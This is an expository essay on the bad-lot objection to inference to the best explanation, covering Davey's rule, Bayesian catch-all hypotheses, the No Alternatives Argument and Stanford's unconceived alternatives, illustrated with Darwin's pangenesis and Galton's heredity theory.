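Iranzo takes three measures of a good explanation from the philosopher Paul Thagard: how many different kinds of fact it covers, how simple it is, and how closely it resembles explanations that work in similar cases. He adds a fourth, which is how few changes it requires to what we already believe. He illustrates the first measure with an example from Peirce, in which we infer that a man is a Catholic priest from his black suit and white collar. Seeing him in the same clothes every morning adds nothing to this explanation, but discovering that he knows Latin strengthens it a good deal.

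But an Anglican vicar might also wear a white collar and know Latin. Someone who had never heard of Anglicans could give the Catholic hypothesis high marks on all four measures and still be wrong. Iranzo admits that he has not shown that explanations with high marks tend to be true, and that without such an argument they may be "arbitrarily far from truth". He has replaced the premise that the lot is good with the premise that good explanations tend to be true, which needs just as much support.

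### A minimum standard

The simplest revision adds a minimum standard. Alan Musgrave proposed that the best explanation must also be "satisfactory" before we may infer it, and Lipton wrote that it must be good enough. According to *On the logical structure of best explanations*, the bad-lot objection and related worries led philosophers to restrict the rule in this way. The restriction would stop the woman with the missing cheese from inferring a prank, because none of her three explanations is any good.

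Dellsén objects that nobody has said what makes an explanation satisfactory. Applying the standard would require an absolute measure of every explanatory virtue, including simplicity, and a way to combine these measures into a single score.

Davey argues that it is also hard to know where to set the standard. If only hypotheses we are already justified in believing can meet it, the inference adds nothing. If it is lower, people can still infer things they aren't justified in believing. In his example, a man finds a mess in the kitchen he shares with two roommates. He is on bad terms with one of them and at once concludes that she made it. In his anger, he doesn't consider that the other roommate might have done it, though a moment's calm thought would show him that this is just as likely. His explanation is perfectly plausible, since any roommate sometimes makes a mess.

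Some philosophers also require the best explanation to be much better than its nearest rival. This does not help, because the angry man has thought of no rival. Davey argues that requiring him to consider some minimum number of hypotheses does not help either, because he could think of seven before he considered the other roommate.

Whether a minimum standard supplies the missing premise depends on what "satisfactory" means. If it means "probably true", anyone who judges an explanation satisfactory has already assumed what van Fraassen wants a reason for. If it means "explains well", someone has to show that good explanations are usually true, which is the problem Iranzo left unsolved.

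### Weaker conclusions

Other philosophers keep the premises and weaken the conclusion, for example by concluding only that the best explanation is approximately true. This helps when the lot contains a theory that gets the main causes right and some details wrong. But it still requires the premise that the lot probably contains something close to the truth. The astronomers who postulated Vulcan, for instance, were not even approximately right about the cause of Mercury's odd orbit.

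The philosopher Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. Lipton later described the best explanation in a similar way, as "likeliest to be true", which Elliott sees as a concession to van Fraassen. We can draw either conclusion without assuming that the truth is in the lot, but neither is enough to decide whether to believe the hypothesis, just as knowing that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain isn't enough to predict whether he will win the Olympics. Schupbach complains that philosophers who retreat to these weaker conclusions have stopped studying the inference that people actually make, since people believe their best explanations outright.

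### A hypothesis worth pursuing

Dellsén prefers to weaken the conclusion differently, in what he considers a partial return to Peirce. On this view, the main purpose of inference to the best explanation is to choose a working hypothesis to organise further research around. The philosophers Dov Gabbay and John Woods similarly hold that one may conclude only that it is permissible to conjecture the hypothesis. The working hypothesis may well be false if the lot is bad. But researchers cannot test a hypothesis that nobody has formulated, so Dellsén thinks they can do no better than to be guided by the best one they have.

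This view needs two qualifications. Researchers can also look for new hypotheses, and how much time they should spend doing so depends on how likely they think it is that the truth is already in the lot. The best explanation is not always the best one to test first, either. A mechanic may start with an unlikely fault because she can check for it in a minute.

Shaffer thinks that scientists may accept the best known hypothesis on the known evidence, as long as they treat the choice as provisional and keep looking for something better. Davey agrees that the best available theory deserves special attention but denies that this attention amounts to belief. Physicists may have good reason to work on string theory, for example, without being justified in believing what it implies about the number of dimensions of space.

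On the Peircean view, researchers can do without the missing premise while they are choosing what to work on, but they need it once the tests are finished and they want to know whether to believe the result. In his later book, Dellsén accepts that high confidence in a theory requires a long and demanding process that may never produce it.

### Davey's rule

Davey keeps belief as the conclusion and makes the premises much harder to satisfy. He does not argue that the best available explanation is usually true, because he finds van Fraassen's case against privilege compelling. His rule is about justification, and it has two conditions. A person is justified in believing a hypothesis H if she is justified in believing both that

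(i) H is the best of all the easily available explanations of the phenomenon, and

(ii) H would remain the best of them if scientific inquiry freely continued.

An explanation is easily available to someone if she could find it without much trouble, even if it has not occurred to her. It might be in a textbook on her desk, or a physicist friend might know it. General relativity was not easily available to the ancient Greeks. Davey admits that the term is vague, but it is clear enough to handle the kitchen example. The angry man could easily have thought of his other roommate, so he is not justified in believing that he has the best of the easily available explanations.

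A person can satisfy condition (i) without listing every easily available explanation. An expert might examine a large sample of rivals and find them all worse than H. She might also reason that if many ingenious people have tried for a long time to find a better explanation and failed, probably no better one is easily available.

Even a thorough search of this kind can fail to justify belief. In the 1820s and 1830s, physicists conceded that Fresnel's wave theory was the best available explanation of various optical phenomena but did not think they were justified in believing it. David Brewster pointed out that the theory did not explain how particular substances, including potassium and gold, interact with light. He therefore had reason to expect that someone would eventually find a better theory. Condition (ii) rules out belief in cases like this.

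Davey's main example of an early-stage inquiry shows that belief can be premature even without such a reason. He imagines someone investigating a rumour that Bigfoot lives in a certain forest, at a time when even the experts know very little about the forest or its wildlife. She searches quickly one winter day and finds nothing. She does not yet satisfy even condition (i), because Bigfoot might come out only at night, hibernate, or hear her coming. She then searches at night and in summer, hides cameras among the trees, and still finds nothing. Now the best easily available explanation is that there is no Bigfoot in the forest.

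But she keeps finding plants and animals that surprise her, and she does not know how much of the forest is habitable. If she later discovers animals that can flee faster than any she has known, an elusive Bigfoot will look more plausible. She has no particular reason to think this will happen or that it won't. So she does not satisfy condition (ii) and should not yet believe that there is no Bigfoot. The true explanation may already be on her list, so condition (ii) protects her from ranking her hypotheses too soon as well as from overlooking some.

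Davey illustrates late-stage inquiry with the inverse-square law, according to which the gravitational attraction between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them. The law explained the orbits of the planets in detail and led astronomers to predict Neptune. Davey thinks these successes make it very unlikely that any rival, even one nobody has thought of, explains the orbits as well. If so, astronomers were justified in believing that the law would remain the best explanation, and therefore in believing the law.

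Davey draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests. A severe test is one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Mayo argues that such a test can count against rivals that nobody has formulated. A detective who learns that a killer was under six feet tall can rule out everyone taller without checking them one by one. The physicist Jean Perrin reasoned similarly about Brownian motion, the jittery movement of tiny particles in a liquid. He argued that any cause outside the liquid would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. He found only uncoordinated motion, so he could rule out all external causes at once.

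Perrin could do this because he knew something that all external causes would have in common. The unconceived rivals to a fundamental theory may have nothing in common except that they contradict it, so it is much harder to work out what a test would show if one of them were true. We need to know this, at least roughly, to know that the theory would probably have failed the test if it were false. Ruling out one kind of rival is also not enough to establish a hypothesis, because rivals of other kinds may remain.

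The inverse-square law is a doubtful example. In 1850, with Neptune found and no sign yet of a better theory, an astronomer would seem to have satisfied both of Davey's conditions, but general relativity later gave a better account of Mercury's orbit. Davey replies that the Newtonian explanation of the planets' motions is still correct, because general relativity yields Newton's mechanics as a limiting case. That is reasonable if the explanation is only about how the planets move. But if it includes the claim that gravity is a force acting between distant bodies, it was overturned, since general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. Davey allows justified beliefs to turn out false, so this does not refute his rule, but it does show that people can seem to satisfy condition (ii) when nobody has conceived the better theory.

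An explanation can also remain the best one available without being true. Davey requires inquiry to continue *freely* so that a dictator cannot make a theory more believable by banning research, but accepts that a natural obstacle can make it easier to be justified in believing a theory. If an asteroid destroys the forest, nobody will find new evidence there, and "there was no Bigfoot" will probably remain the best explanation. But the forest's destruction is not evidence about whether Bigfoot used to live there. Similarly, if Mill was right that some hypotheses are beyond human minds, our best theory of matter could remain the best forever and still be false.

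Davey's rule therefore does not supply the missing premise but requires people to have good grounds for condition (ii), which plays much the same role. Still, condition (ii) is easier to investigate than van Fraassen's premise, because one can ask how hard people have looked for rivals, how severely they have tested the hypothesis, and how well they understand the subject. The householder can satisfy the condition easily because she knows a great deal about houses and burglars, whereas particle physicists know much less about what undiscovered theories of matter might be like.

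Davey himself raises another difficulty, which he calls the redundancy objection. Anyone with enough evidence to satisfy his two conditions may already have enough to believe the hypothesis directly. Davey (2023), in *On inferring explanations and inference to the best explanation*, had already argued that people can often infer an explanation from their evidence without such a rule. He leaves open whether the objection is fatal. If it is, his rule escapes the bad-lot objection but is unnecessary. For example, an astronomer who concluded from the discovery of Neptune that no rival could match Newton's law would already have reason to believe the law, without comparing it with other explanations.

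## Giving probability to hypotheses nobody has formulated

None of these rules provides a way to estimate how likely it is that the truth lies outside the lot. Bayesian philosophers, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, have tried to address this by including the unformulated hypotheses in the calculation.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes's theorem starts from a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Each has a *prior*, its probability before the new evidence E, and a *likelihood*, the probability of E if that hypothesis is true. To find a hypothesis's *posterior*, its probability after the evidence, one multiplies its prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products for the whole list:

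P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) P(E | Hₙ)].

The posteriors always add up to 1, so someone who leaves the true hypothesis off her list will divide all her confidence among false ones. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed ending the list with a *catch-all hypothesis*, the statement that none of the formulated hypotheses is true, so that at least one hypothesis on the list must be true. The statisticians L. J. Savage and George Barnard had already discussed the idea. In their exchange, which appears in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), Savage argued that a "something else" hypothesis is workable as long as one can honestly consider it rather improbable.

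Suppose a doctor suspects one of two lung diseases. She gives the first a prior of 0.5, the second 0.3, and the catch-all, that the patient has neither, 0.2. An X-ray then shows a shadow that appears in 60 per cent of patients with the first disease and 20 per cent of patients with the second. To update her probabilities, she also needs to know how probable the shadow is if the patient has neither.

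| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.1 | Posterior if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disease | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Second disease | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Catch-all | 0.2 | unknown | 0.05 | 0.33 |

If the catch-all has a likelihood of 0.1, the three products are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.02, and the first disease has a probability of 0.30/0.38, or 0.79. If the likelihood is 0.9 instead, the last product is 0.18 and the first disease has a probability of 0.30/0.54, or 0.56. In both cases, the first disease is five times as likely as the second.

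The doctor can at least set limits on the first disease's posterior probability. The catch-all's unknown likelihood must lie between 0 and 1, so the posterior must lie between 0.54 and 0.83. The upper limit is the disease's probability given that the truth is in the lot. The range is this narrow only because she gave the catch-all a small prior. If she had given it 0.5 and kept the ratio of the other two priors the same, the range would have been 0.26 to 0.83.

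She could perhaps estimate the missing likelihood from the records of past patients who turned out to have neither disease. Nobody has such records for theories of matter. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), points out that the catch-all covers every hypothesis nobody has yet conceived. Its likelihood is an average over all of them, including some that would make the evidence certain and others that would make it nearly impossible. Salmon calls the problem "utterly intractable", because solving it would mean predicting the future of science.

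### How much probability to leave for the unknown

The catch-all's prior is also hard to set. According to Salmon, Shimony thought that experience has shown science to be difficult, so the explicit hypotheses should get fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, add that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all's prior a numerical value.

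However, Shimony's *tempering condition* requires giving every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough that people could come to accept it by the end of an investigation. The philosopher Paul Teller objected that it is a factual question whether seriously proposed hypotheses are more likely than others to be close to the truth, so nobody can settle it before looking at the world. His objection resembles van Fraassen's complaint about privilege.

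In *Vindication*, his reply to Teller, Shimony agrees that experience has to play a part. People have learned something about which circumstances favour good guesses, such as knowing a subject thoroughly and using earlier successes as models, and they can count a proposal made in such circumstances as serious. But he thinks experience alone cannot justify the step from past successes to the truth of universal laws. So he adds the practical argument that people who want systematic knowledge lose nothing by giving serious proposals a chance, and might lose everything by refusing. This is a good reason to investigate a proposal, just as the walker at the crevasse had a good reason to jump, but it is not evidence that the proposal is true.

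### Comparing only the named theories

Salmon's solution is to stop calculating the probability of single theories. If one writes out Bayes's theorem for two theories and divides one equation by the other, the denominators cancel, and the catch-all disappears with them:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

For the doctor, this is (0.5/0.3) × (0.6/0.2) = 5. Someone who initially prefers one theory by some factor should switch to its rival when the evidence favours the rival by a larger factor.

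With enough evidence, the probabilities someone starts with stop mattering much. Suppose she thinks a coin is ten times as likely to be fair as to land heads 63 per cent of the time, and then sees 315 heads in 500 tosses. The biased hypothesis makes that result about 27 million times as probable as the fair one does, so she should now consider the coin more than two million times as likely to be biased in this way as to be fair. But she cannot learn from any number of tosses how these two hypotheses compare with ones she has not thought of.

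Salmon also applies the formula to astronomy in Galileo's time. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre, Copernicus put the sun there, and Tycho Brahe had the sun circle the earth while the other planets circled the sun. Through his telescope, Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Copernicus's and Tycho's systems predicted with certainty and Ptolemy's ruled out. But nobody could detect the yearly shift in the stars' positions that a moving earth should produce. Copernicans could explain this by supposing that the stars are enormously far away. Adding that claim to the theory raises its likelihood to 1 but lowers its prior, because people at the time found the claim implausible. Salmon concludes that Tycho's system, though false, was clearly the best available until Newton.

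Salmon says that his formula does not evaluate any theory in isolation. He thinks scientists lose little by this, because he agrees with the historian Thomas Kuhn that they never abandon a theory until they have a rival to replace it. Van Fraassen could accept this, since he already grants that people can weigh the available theories against each other. But the doctor still needs the probability itself to decide whether a dangerous treatment is worth the risk.

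Looking only at the ratio between two theories can hide a problem they share, as Brewster's doubts about the wave theory of light show. The ratio strongly favoured waves over particles, but Brewster had discovered that a gas can block light of one precise colour and let through light of a very slightly different colour. He could see no way for the wave theory to explain this, and the particle theory could not explain it either. Salmon comments that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at this point. The absorption turned out to depend on the structure of atoms, which classical physics could not explain.

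### Taking probability from the catch-all

New theories are a further problem for Bayesians because a hypothesis missing from the original list in effect has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) discusses a remedy, which is to "shave off" some of the catch-all's probability and give it to the new theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newly discovered disease that could explain a patient's symptoms. The disease is added to the list of possible causes, and the catch-all then covers only the diseases that are still unknown. If the catch-all had a probability of 0.2, the doctor might move 0.05 of that to the new disease, leaving 0.15. The two original diseases would stay at 0.5 and 0.3.

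Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Earman worried shaving off would give later theories smaller and smaller priors, until a new one had hardly any chance. If the catch-all started at 0.2 and every new theory took half of what remained, the tenth would start at about 0.0002. It would need evidence favouring it by more than 2,500 to 1 to become as probable as a theory that started at 0.5. Strong evidence can overcome this handicap, but the handicap is arbitrary because it depends on the order in which people happened to think of the theories. Earman also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which the range of possibilities itself changes.

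### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn develop the idea with the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she gave these two hypotheses equal priors and considers no others, she should be about 99.99997 per cent sure that the kitchen is careless.

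But even a careless kitchen would very rarely produce five infected dishes out of five, so the inspector thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. Her result is suspicious because she could easily have got one that fitted her first two hypotheses better, such as five negatives, which a careful kitchen would give about 95 per cent of the time. Improbability alone would not make it suspicious, since any exact series of a hundred coin tosses is also extremely improbable, and nobody doubts a coin for that reason.

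Meeting Savage's condition, that "something else" should be rather improbable, would not have protected her. Suppose she had given the catch-all a prior of only 1 per cent and split the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. If the catch-all made five positives even 10 per cent probable, its posterior probability would be about 86 per cent. A catch-all with a small prior is safe to ignore only if some named hypothesis makes the evidence reasonably probable.

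The inspector has already updated on the five results by the time she thinks of the strips, and updating on them again would change nothing. Yet they are her only reason for suspecting the strips. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two ways of handling it, which they call *vocal* and *silent* open-minded Bayesianism:

- In the vocal version, she writes the catch-all's prior as τ without giving it a value, and multiplies the priors of the named hypotheses by 1 − τ. She leaves the catch-all's likelihood blank too. When she thinks of the strips, she takes a prior for that hypothesis out of τ, as if it had been there from the start, and then applies Bayes's theorem to the old results. Her posteriors all contain unknowns, but these cancel when she compares two named hypotheses.
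- In the silent version, she does not mention the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being in her current lot. When she adds a hypothesis, she chooses its current probability directly and scales the others down, keeping their ratios the same.

The vocal version is cumbersome, and the silent version leaves the inspector so free to choose the new hypothesis's probability that she may set it without using the old evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend using the silent version until a new hypothesis is proposed, switching to the vocal version to add it, and then returning to the silent version. If the inspector gives all three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The probability of a careless kitchen falls from near certainty to about 0.03 per cent, even though she has tested no more dishes.

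All these figures still assume that the truth is one of the three hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept this limitation. The inspector can use their method to decide what to believe only if she supposes, for the time being, that the truth is in her lot. Someone who thought the catch-all was almost certainly true could use the same method and get exactly the same ratios. So the method lets the inspector add new theories consistently, but it does not supply van Fraassen's missing premise.

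Leaving τ blank is also their answer to Earman's worry that new theories will use up the catch-all's probability, since a catch-all with no definite probability cannot run out of it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, find it unclear what an indefinite probability means. If τ has a definite but unknown value, that value limits how much probability new theories can take, and Earman's worry returns. If τ has no value at all, it is hard to see what it means to subtract from it.

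They also prove that the method loses one of the main attractions of Bayesianism. If the truth is on a standard Bayesian's list from the start, her predictions are practically certain to converge on the correct ones as evidence accumulates. Open-minded Bayesians have no such guarantee, even after someone has formulated the true hypothesis, because people could keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to the evidence so far. For example, after ten tosses of a fair coin, someone could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that series. This hypothesis makes the ten results 1,024 times as probable as the true one does. When a later toss refutes it, someone can propose another that fits all the tosses up to then.

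Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for old evidence and limiting their priors. Under this rule, the food inspector would have to keep testing. Each further positive result would favour contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by five to one, but the first five results would not count. This seems too strict in her case, since contaminated strips are an ordinary possibility she could have listed before she ordered. The rule is more reasonable when someone has built a hypothesis around the data. The two cases look the same in the mathematics, so choosing a rule takes some judgement about where the hypothesis came from.

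### When scientists look for rivals and find none

These methods allow for unconceived theories, but they do not provide evidence about how many there are. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, argue that a failed search for rivals can be such evidence. They have in mind fields like string theory, whose distinctive predictions are far beyond the reach of present experiments, and whose supporters trust it partly because nobody has found anything else that does the job. The argument uses four variables:

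- T: the theory H is empirically adequate (right about everything observable).
- F: scientists have tried hard to find an alternative to H and have not found one.
- Y: the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints as H, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
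- D: how difficult it is to find an alternative, which includes how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.

The conclusion is that F raises the probability of T. This follows from five conditions:

1. For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, learning that nobody has found one does not change the probability of T.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
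3. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the search will fail, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that H is empirically adequate.
5. There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives for which the larger number makes both T and, at some level of difficulty, F strictly less likely.

The fourth condition rests on the assumption that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from those that fit the data. The more such theories there are, the more likely scientists are to have picked a wrong one.

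The proof is short. Let yₖ be the probability that there are exactly k alternatives. Let tₖ be the probability of T in that case, and fₖ the probability of F, averaged over the levels of difficulty. Then P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) equals the sum, over all pairs of numbers i < k, of

yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ).

By conditions 3 and 4, neither bracket is ever negative, and by condition 5 at least one of the terms is positive. So T and F are positively correlated. Both are more likely when there are few alternatives, though they have no direct connection.

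The same failure might also just mean that the problem is hard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are either 2 or 20 alternatives, with equal probability. H has a 0.4 chance of being adequate if there are 2 and a 0.05 chance if there are 20, so its overall probability is 0.225. The chance that scientists find no alternative is as follows:

| | 2 alternatives | 20 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
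| Easy search | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Hard search | 0.90 | 0.80 |

If we know the search is easy, its failure raises H's probability from 0.225 to 0.36. If we know it is hard, the failure raises H's probability only to about 0.24, because scientists would probably have found nothing anyway. If we consider easy and hard equally likely, the failure raises H's probability to 0.26 and the probability that the search is hard from 0.5 to 0.79. In this example, the failure is stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that H is true.

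Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the support is always strong. Its strength depends on how many people looked for alternatives, for how long and with what incentives. A thousand physicists trained to work on the same theory may be less likely to find a rival than a hundred with a reason to replace it. Dellsén, in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, similarly argues that the likelihood that a theory has undiscovered rivals depends on social and historical factors such as the structure of scientific communities.

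The conclusion is also weaker than scientific realism. Dawid and colleagues count theories with identical predictions as one theory, so Bohm's mechanics does not count as an alternative to standard quantum mechanics. They do this partly because one can always construct infinitely many theories that differ from H only in unobservable ways. If these counted, the argument could fail. The argument therefore supports H's empirical adequacy but not its truth.

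Theories that differ only in some detail count as one theory. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that only some version of the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, could account for the data, but they had no such confidence in any particular version. Experimenters found a Higgs particle in 2012, so in this case the lack of alternatives was a good guide, but only to the general mechanism.

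The argument works for anyone who is less than certain of the sceptical claim that there are always infinitely many alternatives. But its strength depends heavily on how probable she thought it was that there were only a few. In the example with an easy search, if she had given 2 alternatives a prior of 1 per cent instead of 50, the failed search would have raised H's probability only from about 0.05 to 0.08.

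According to *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Tushar Menon objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the argument gives significant support only if one adjusts the priors for the number of alternatives in an implausible way. Dawid replies there that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful field of research. Van Basshuysen objects in *Dawid et al.’s No Alternatives Argument* that the proof begs the question, since it cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept that something other than empirical evidence can support a theory. The five conditions do assume most of what such an empiricist would deny, including that an unsuccessful search bears on how many theories there are. But most people would accept that an unsuccessful search for lost keys bears on where the keys are, so the empiricist needs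 to explain why theories are different.

Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the priors on a field's track record. If many theories always fitted the available data, scientists would usually pick one that later failed. So when similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, and by analogy the new theory probably has few too. Dawid and colleagues admit that this argument is informal and only partly justifies the priors. It also depends on the record, because if a field's theories predicted well for decades and then gave way to theories nobody had conceived, that would be evidence that alternatives are plentiful and hard to find.

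## Stanford's historical argument from theories nobody had conceived

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, thinks the history of fundamental science supports the bad-lot objection. He argues that scientists have repeatedly replaced their best theory with one that nobody had conceived when they accepted the earlier theory. He first made the argument in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) and developed it in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

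Philosophers who wanted to show that evidence cannot settle the choice between theories had usually looked for rivals that make exactly the same predictions. Some offered recipes for producing such a rival to any theory, for example by supposing that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make the theory look true. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination, Stanford argues that these recipes only restate Descartes's evil demon problem, which is as much a reason to doubt that tables exist as to doubt that electrons do. He is interested in rivals that scientists would take seriously. These need not make the same predictions as the accepted theory, so later evidence may decide between them. But if there is nearly always another serious rival that nobody has thought of, scientists are never in a position to believe the theory they have.

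### The argument step by step

Stanford counts inference to the best explanation as a form of eliminative inference, because scientists who use it also end up with one theory after setting its rivals aside. His argument runs:

1. Eliminative inference is reliable only when people can be reasonably sure that they have considered all the likely, plausible or reasonable alternatives.
2. Scientists working on fundamental theories have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that their own evidence supported about as well as the theory they accepted, and that later scientists went on to accept.
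3. Present scientists are probably no better at thinking of all the serious alternatives.
4. So there are probably serious, well-supported alternatives to present fundamental theories that nobody has conceived.
5. So eliminative inference does not justify believing those theories.

Stanford calls the inference from past scientists to present ones the *new induction*.

Stanford's condition for reliable elimination does not require anyone to consider every logical possibility. The householder can trust her inference to a burglary without considering that a bear got in and carried off her jewellery, but not if she has forgotten a housemate with debts. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, points out that "likely", "plausible" and "reasonable" are vague, which makes it hard to say when someone has considered enough alternatives. Stanford has a workable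 test for past science, where he counts an alternative as serious if a scientific community later accepted it. Nobody can apply that test to the unconceived alternatives to today's theories, so the case that serious ones exist depends on induction from past science.

In mechanics, for example, Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, Descartes's to Newton's, and Newton's to the theories physicists use now. Stanford holds that the evidence available in each period also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had yet conceived. He grants that present theories are much better confirmed than any rivals scientists have developed, and that history provides only fallible evidence that further rivals exist.

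The philosophers of science John Norton and John Earman have pointed to cases in which scientists eliminate rivals from a systematically organised space of possibilities. According to Marshall's notes on Stanford's book (*Stanford*, 2021), Stanford replies that even if a list of possibilities is complete given certain background theories, scientists may have overlooked alternatives to those theories. The biologist's complete list of family trees depends on background assumptions in the same way.

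### Duhem's version of the problem

Stanford traces the problem to *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), in which Duhem warned that refuting the particle theory of light would not establish the wave theory. Einstein had proposed light quanta the year before, and Duhem's caution proved justified when physicists eventually concluded that light is neither a stream of Newton's particles nor a vibration in a mechanical medium.

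The worry is much older than Duhem. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote that astronomers' models might be false even though they fitted the observed motions of the stars, because those motions might be accounted for in some other way that people had not yet understood.

Duhem asked whether physicists could ever dare to say that no other hypothesis is imaginable. A realist can admit that they could not and still think it unlikely that they have overlooked a serious alternative. Stanford therefore asks how often scientists have overlooked one, and he extends the question beyond physics.

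### Darwin's pangenesis

Philosophers had usually debated scientific realism using examples from physics. Stanford turned to the history of biology, as Brigandt (2007) notes in his *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp*. His main evidence comes from three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He published the Darwin case separately in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006).

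Darwin wanted to explain several facts together. Children resemble their parents but sometimes show a trait last seen in a grandparent or more distant ancestor. Some animals can regrow a lost limb. He also believed, as many biologists then did, that parents can pass on changes acquired during their lives, such as the effects of using an organ heavily.

In 1868 Darwin proposed his "provisional hypothesis of pangenesis", which held that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive organs, from which parents pass them on to their offspring. On this hypothesis, children resemble their parents because gemmules from the parents' bodies direct their growth. Ancestral traits reappear because gemmules can lie dormant for generations. A limb grows back because gemmules gather at the wound. Children inherit changes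 a parent acquired because altered cells throw off altered gemmules.

Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, summarise what Stanford thinks Darwin missed. Pangenesis is a *linear* theory, in which the parent's body causes the features of the child's body. In a *common-cause* theory, such as modern genetics, the two bodies are alike because the same hereditary material shaped both. Linear inheritance is like photographing a print, while common-cause inheritance is like making two prints from one negative. The pictures match either way, but a scratch on the original print shows up in the copy only if the copy is a photograph of that print. Stanford argues that a common-cause theory would have explained the facts of heredity as well as pangenesis did, and that Darwin failed to think of such a theory rather than considering and rejecting it.

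The best evidence for this is an exchange between Darwin and his cousin Francis Galton, who had developed a theory largely of the common-cause kind. In a letter to Darwin of 3 November 1875, Galton listed two differences between their theories. He thought the reproductive elements form as early as any other part of the body and do not form by collecting particles that circulate in it. He also thought the parent's body was of secondary importance in heredity, because it was only a sample of the material that mattered.

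Darwin then read a proof of Galton's essay. He replied on 7 November 1875 that he could not fully grasp "what are the points on which we differ". He also asked where Galton got the innumerable gemmules in all the sperm a male produces in his lifetime. This question is pressing for someone who assumes the body has to supply them. If Darwin had already considered and rejected a common-cause theory, he would presumably have recognised one when his cousin Galton sent it to him.

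But the letter also supports a less dramatic reading. Darwin complained that Galton had left terms such as "stirp", "sept" and "residue" undefined, and he doubted that many readers would understand the essay. He also raised objections. Each year he attributed more to the inherited effects of use and disuse, and on one point, probably the inheritance of injuries, he had received new cases and no longer had "a shadow of doubt". So Darwin did not think the evidence supported the two theories equally.

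Galton thought much of the evidence that acquired traits are inherited was poor. The physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard had operated on guinea pigs to give them epilepsy and reported that their young inherited it. Galton replied that the young might have imitated the convulsions they saw, and that nobody had shown they inherited the damage to the spinal cord. His theory also allowed a small amount of acquired inheritance, so one or two convincing cases would not have refuted it.

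There is also testimony from the biologist George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, that Darwin had thought of the alternative. Romanes recalled long conversations with Darwin in 1874 and said that Darwin then guided him through more than five years of experiments on the inheritance of acquired characters. The experiments all failed, and Romanes never published them. He insisted that Darwin had recognized the logical possibility of what biologists later called the continuity of the germ-plasm, and had wanted to disprove it. But Romanes wrote this after the idea had become famous, while defending Darwin's reputation. Even if he was right, Darwin may have considered the bare possibility without seeing that it could be developed into a theory as powerful as his own.

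### Galton's stirp

Galton at first admired pangenesis. He tested it by transfusing blood between rabbits, assuming that gemmules in the donors' blood would affect the recipients' offspring. They did not, and he gave up the idea that hereditary particles normally circulate through the body.

In *A Theory of Heredity* (1876), Galton used the word *stirp* for all the germs in a newly fertilised egg. He proposed that only a few of these germs develop into the body, while the rest remain latent, multiply and help form the stirps of the next generation. He argued that people must carry latent germs because they can pass on ancestral traits they do not have themselves.

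Galton compared the stirp to a nation and the body to its elected representatives. If a nation is closely divided, a small change in circumstances can produce a very different parliament. Brothers and sisters can likewise turn out very different even though they started with similar stirps. Galton also collected information on twins who grew from a single egg. Most were extremely alike, but he reported a smaller group, perhaps a quarter the size of the first, in which the twins in each pair were completely unlike each other.

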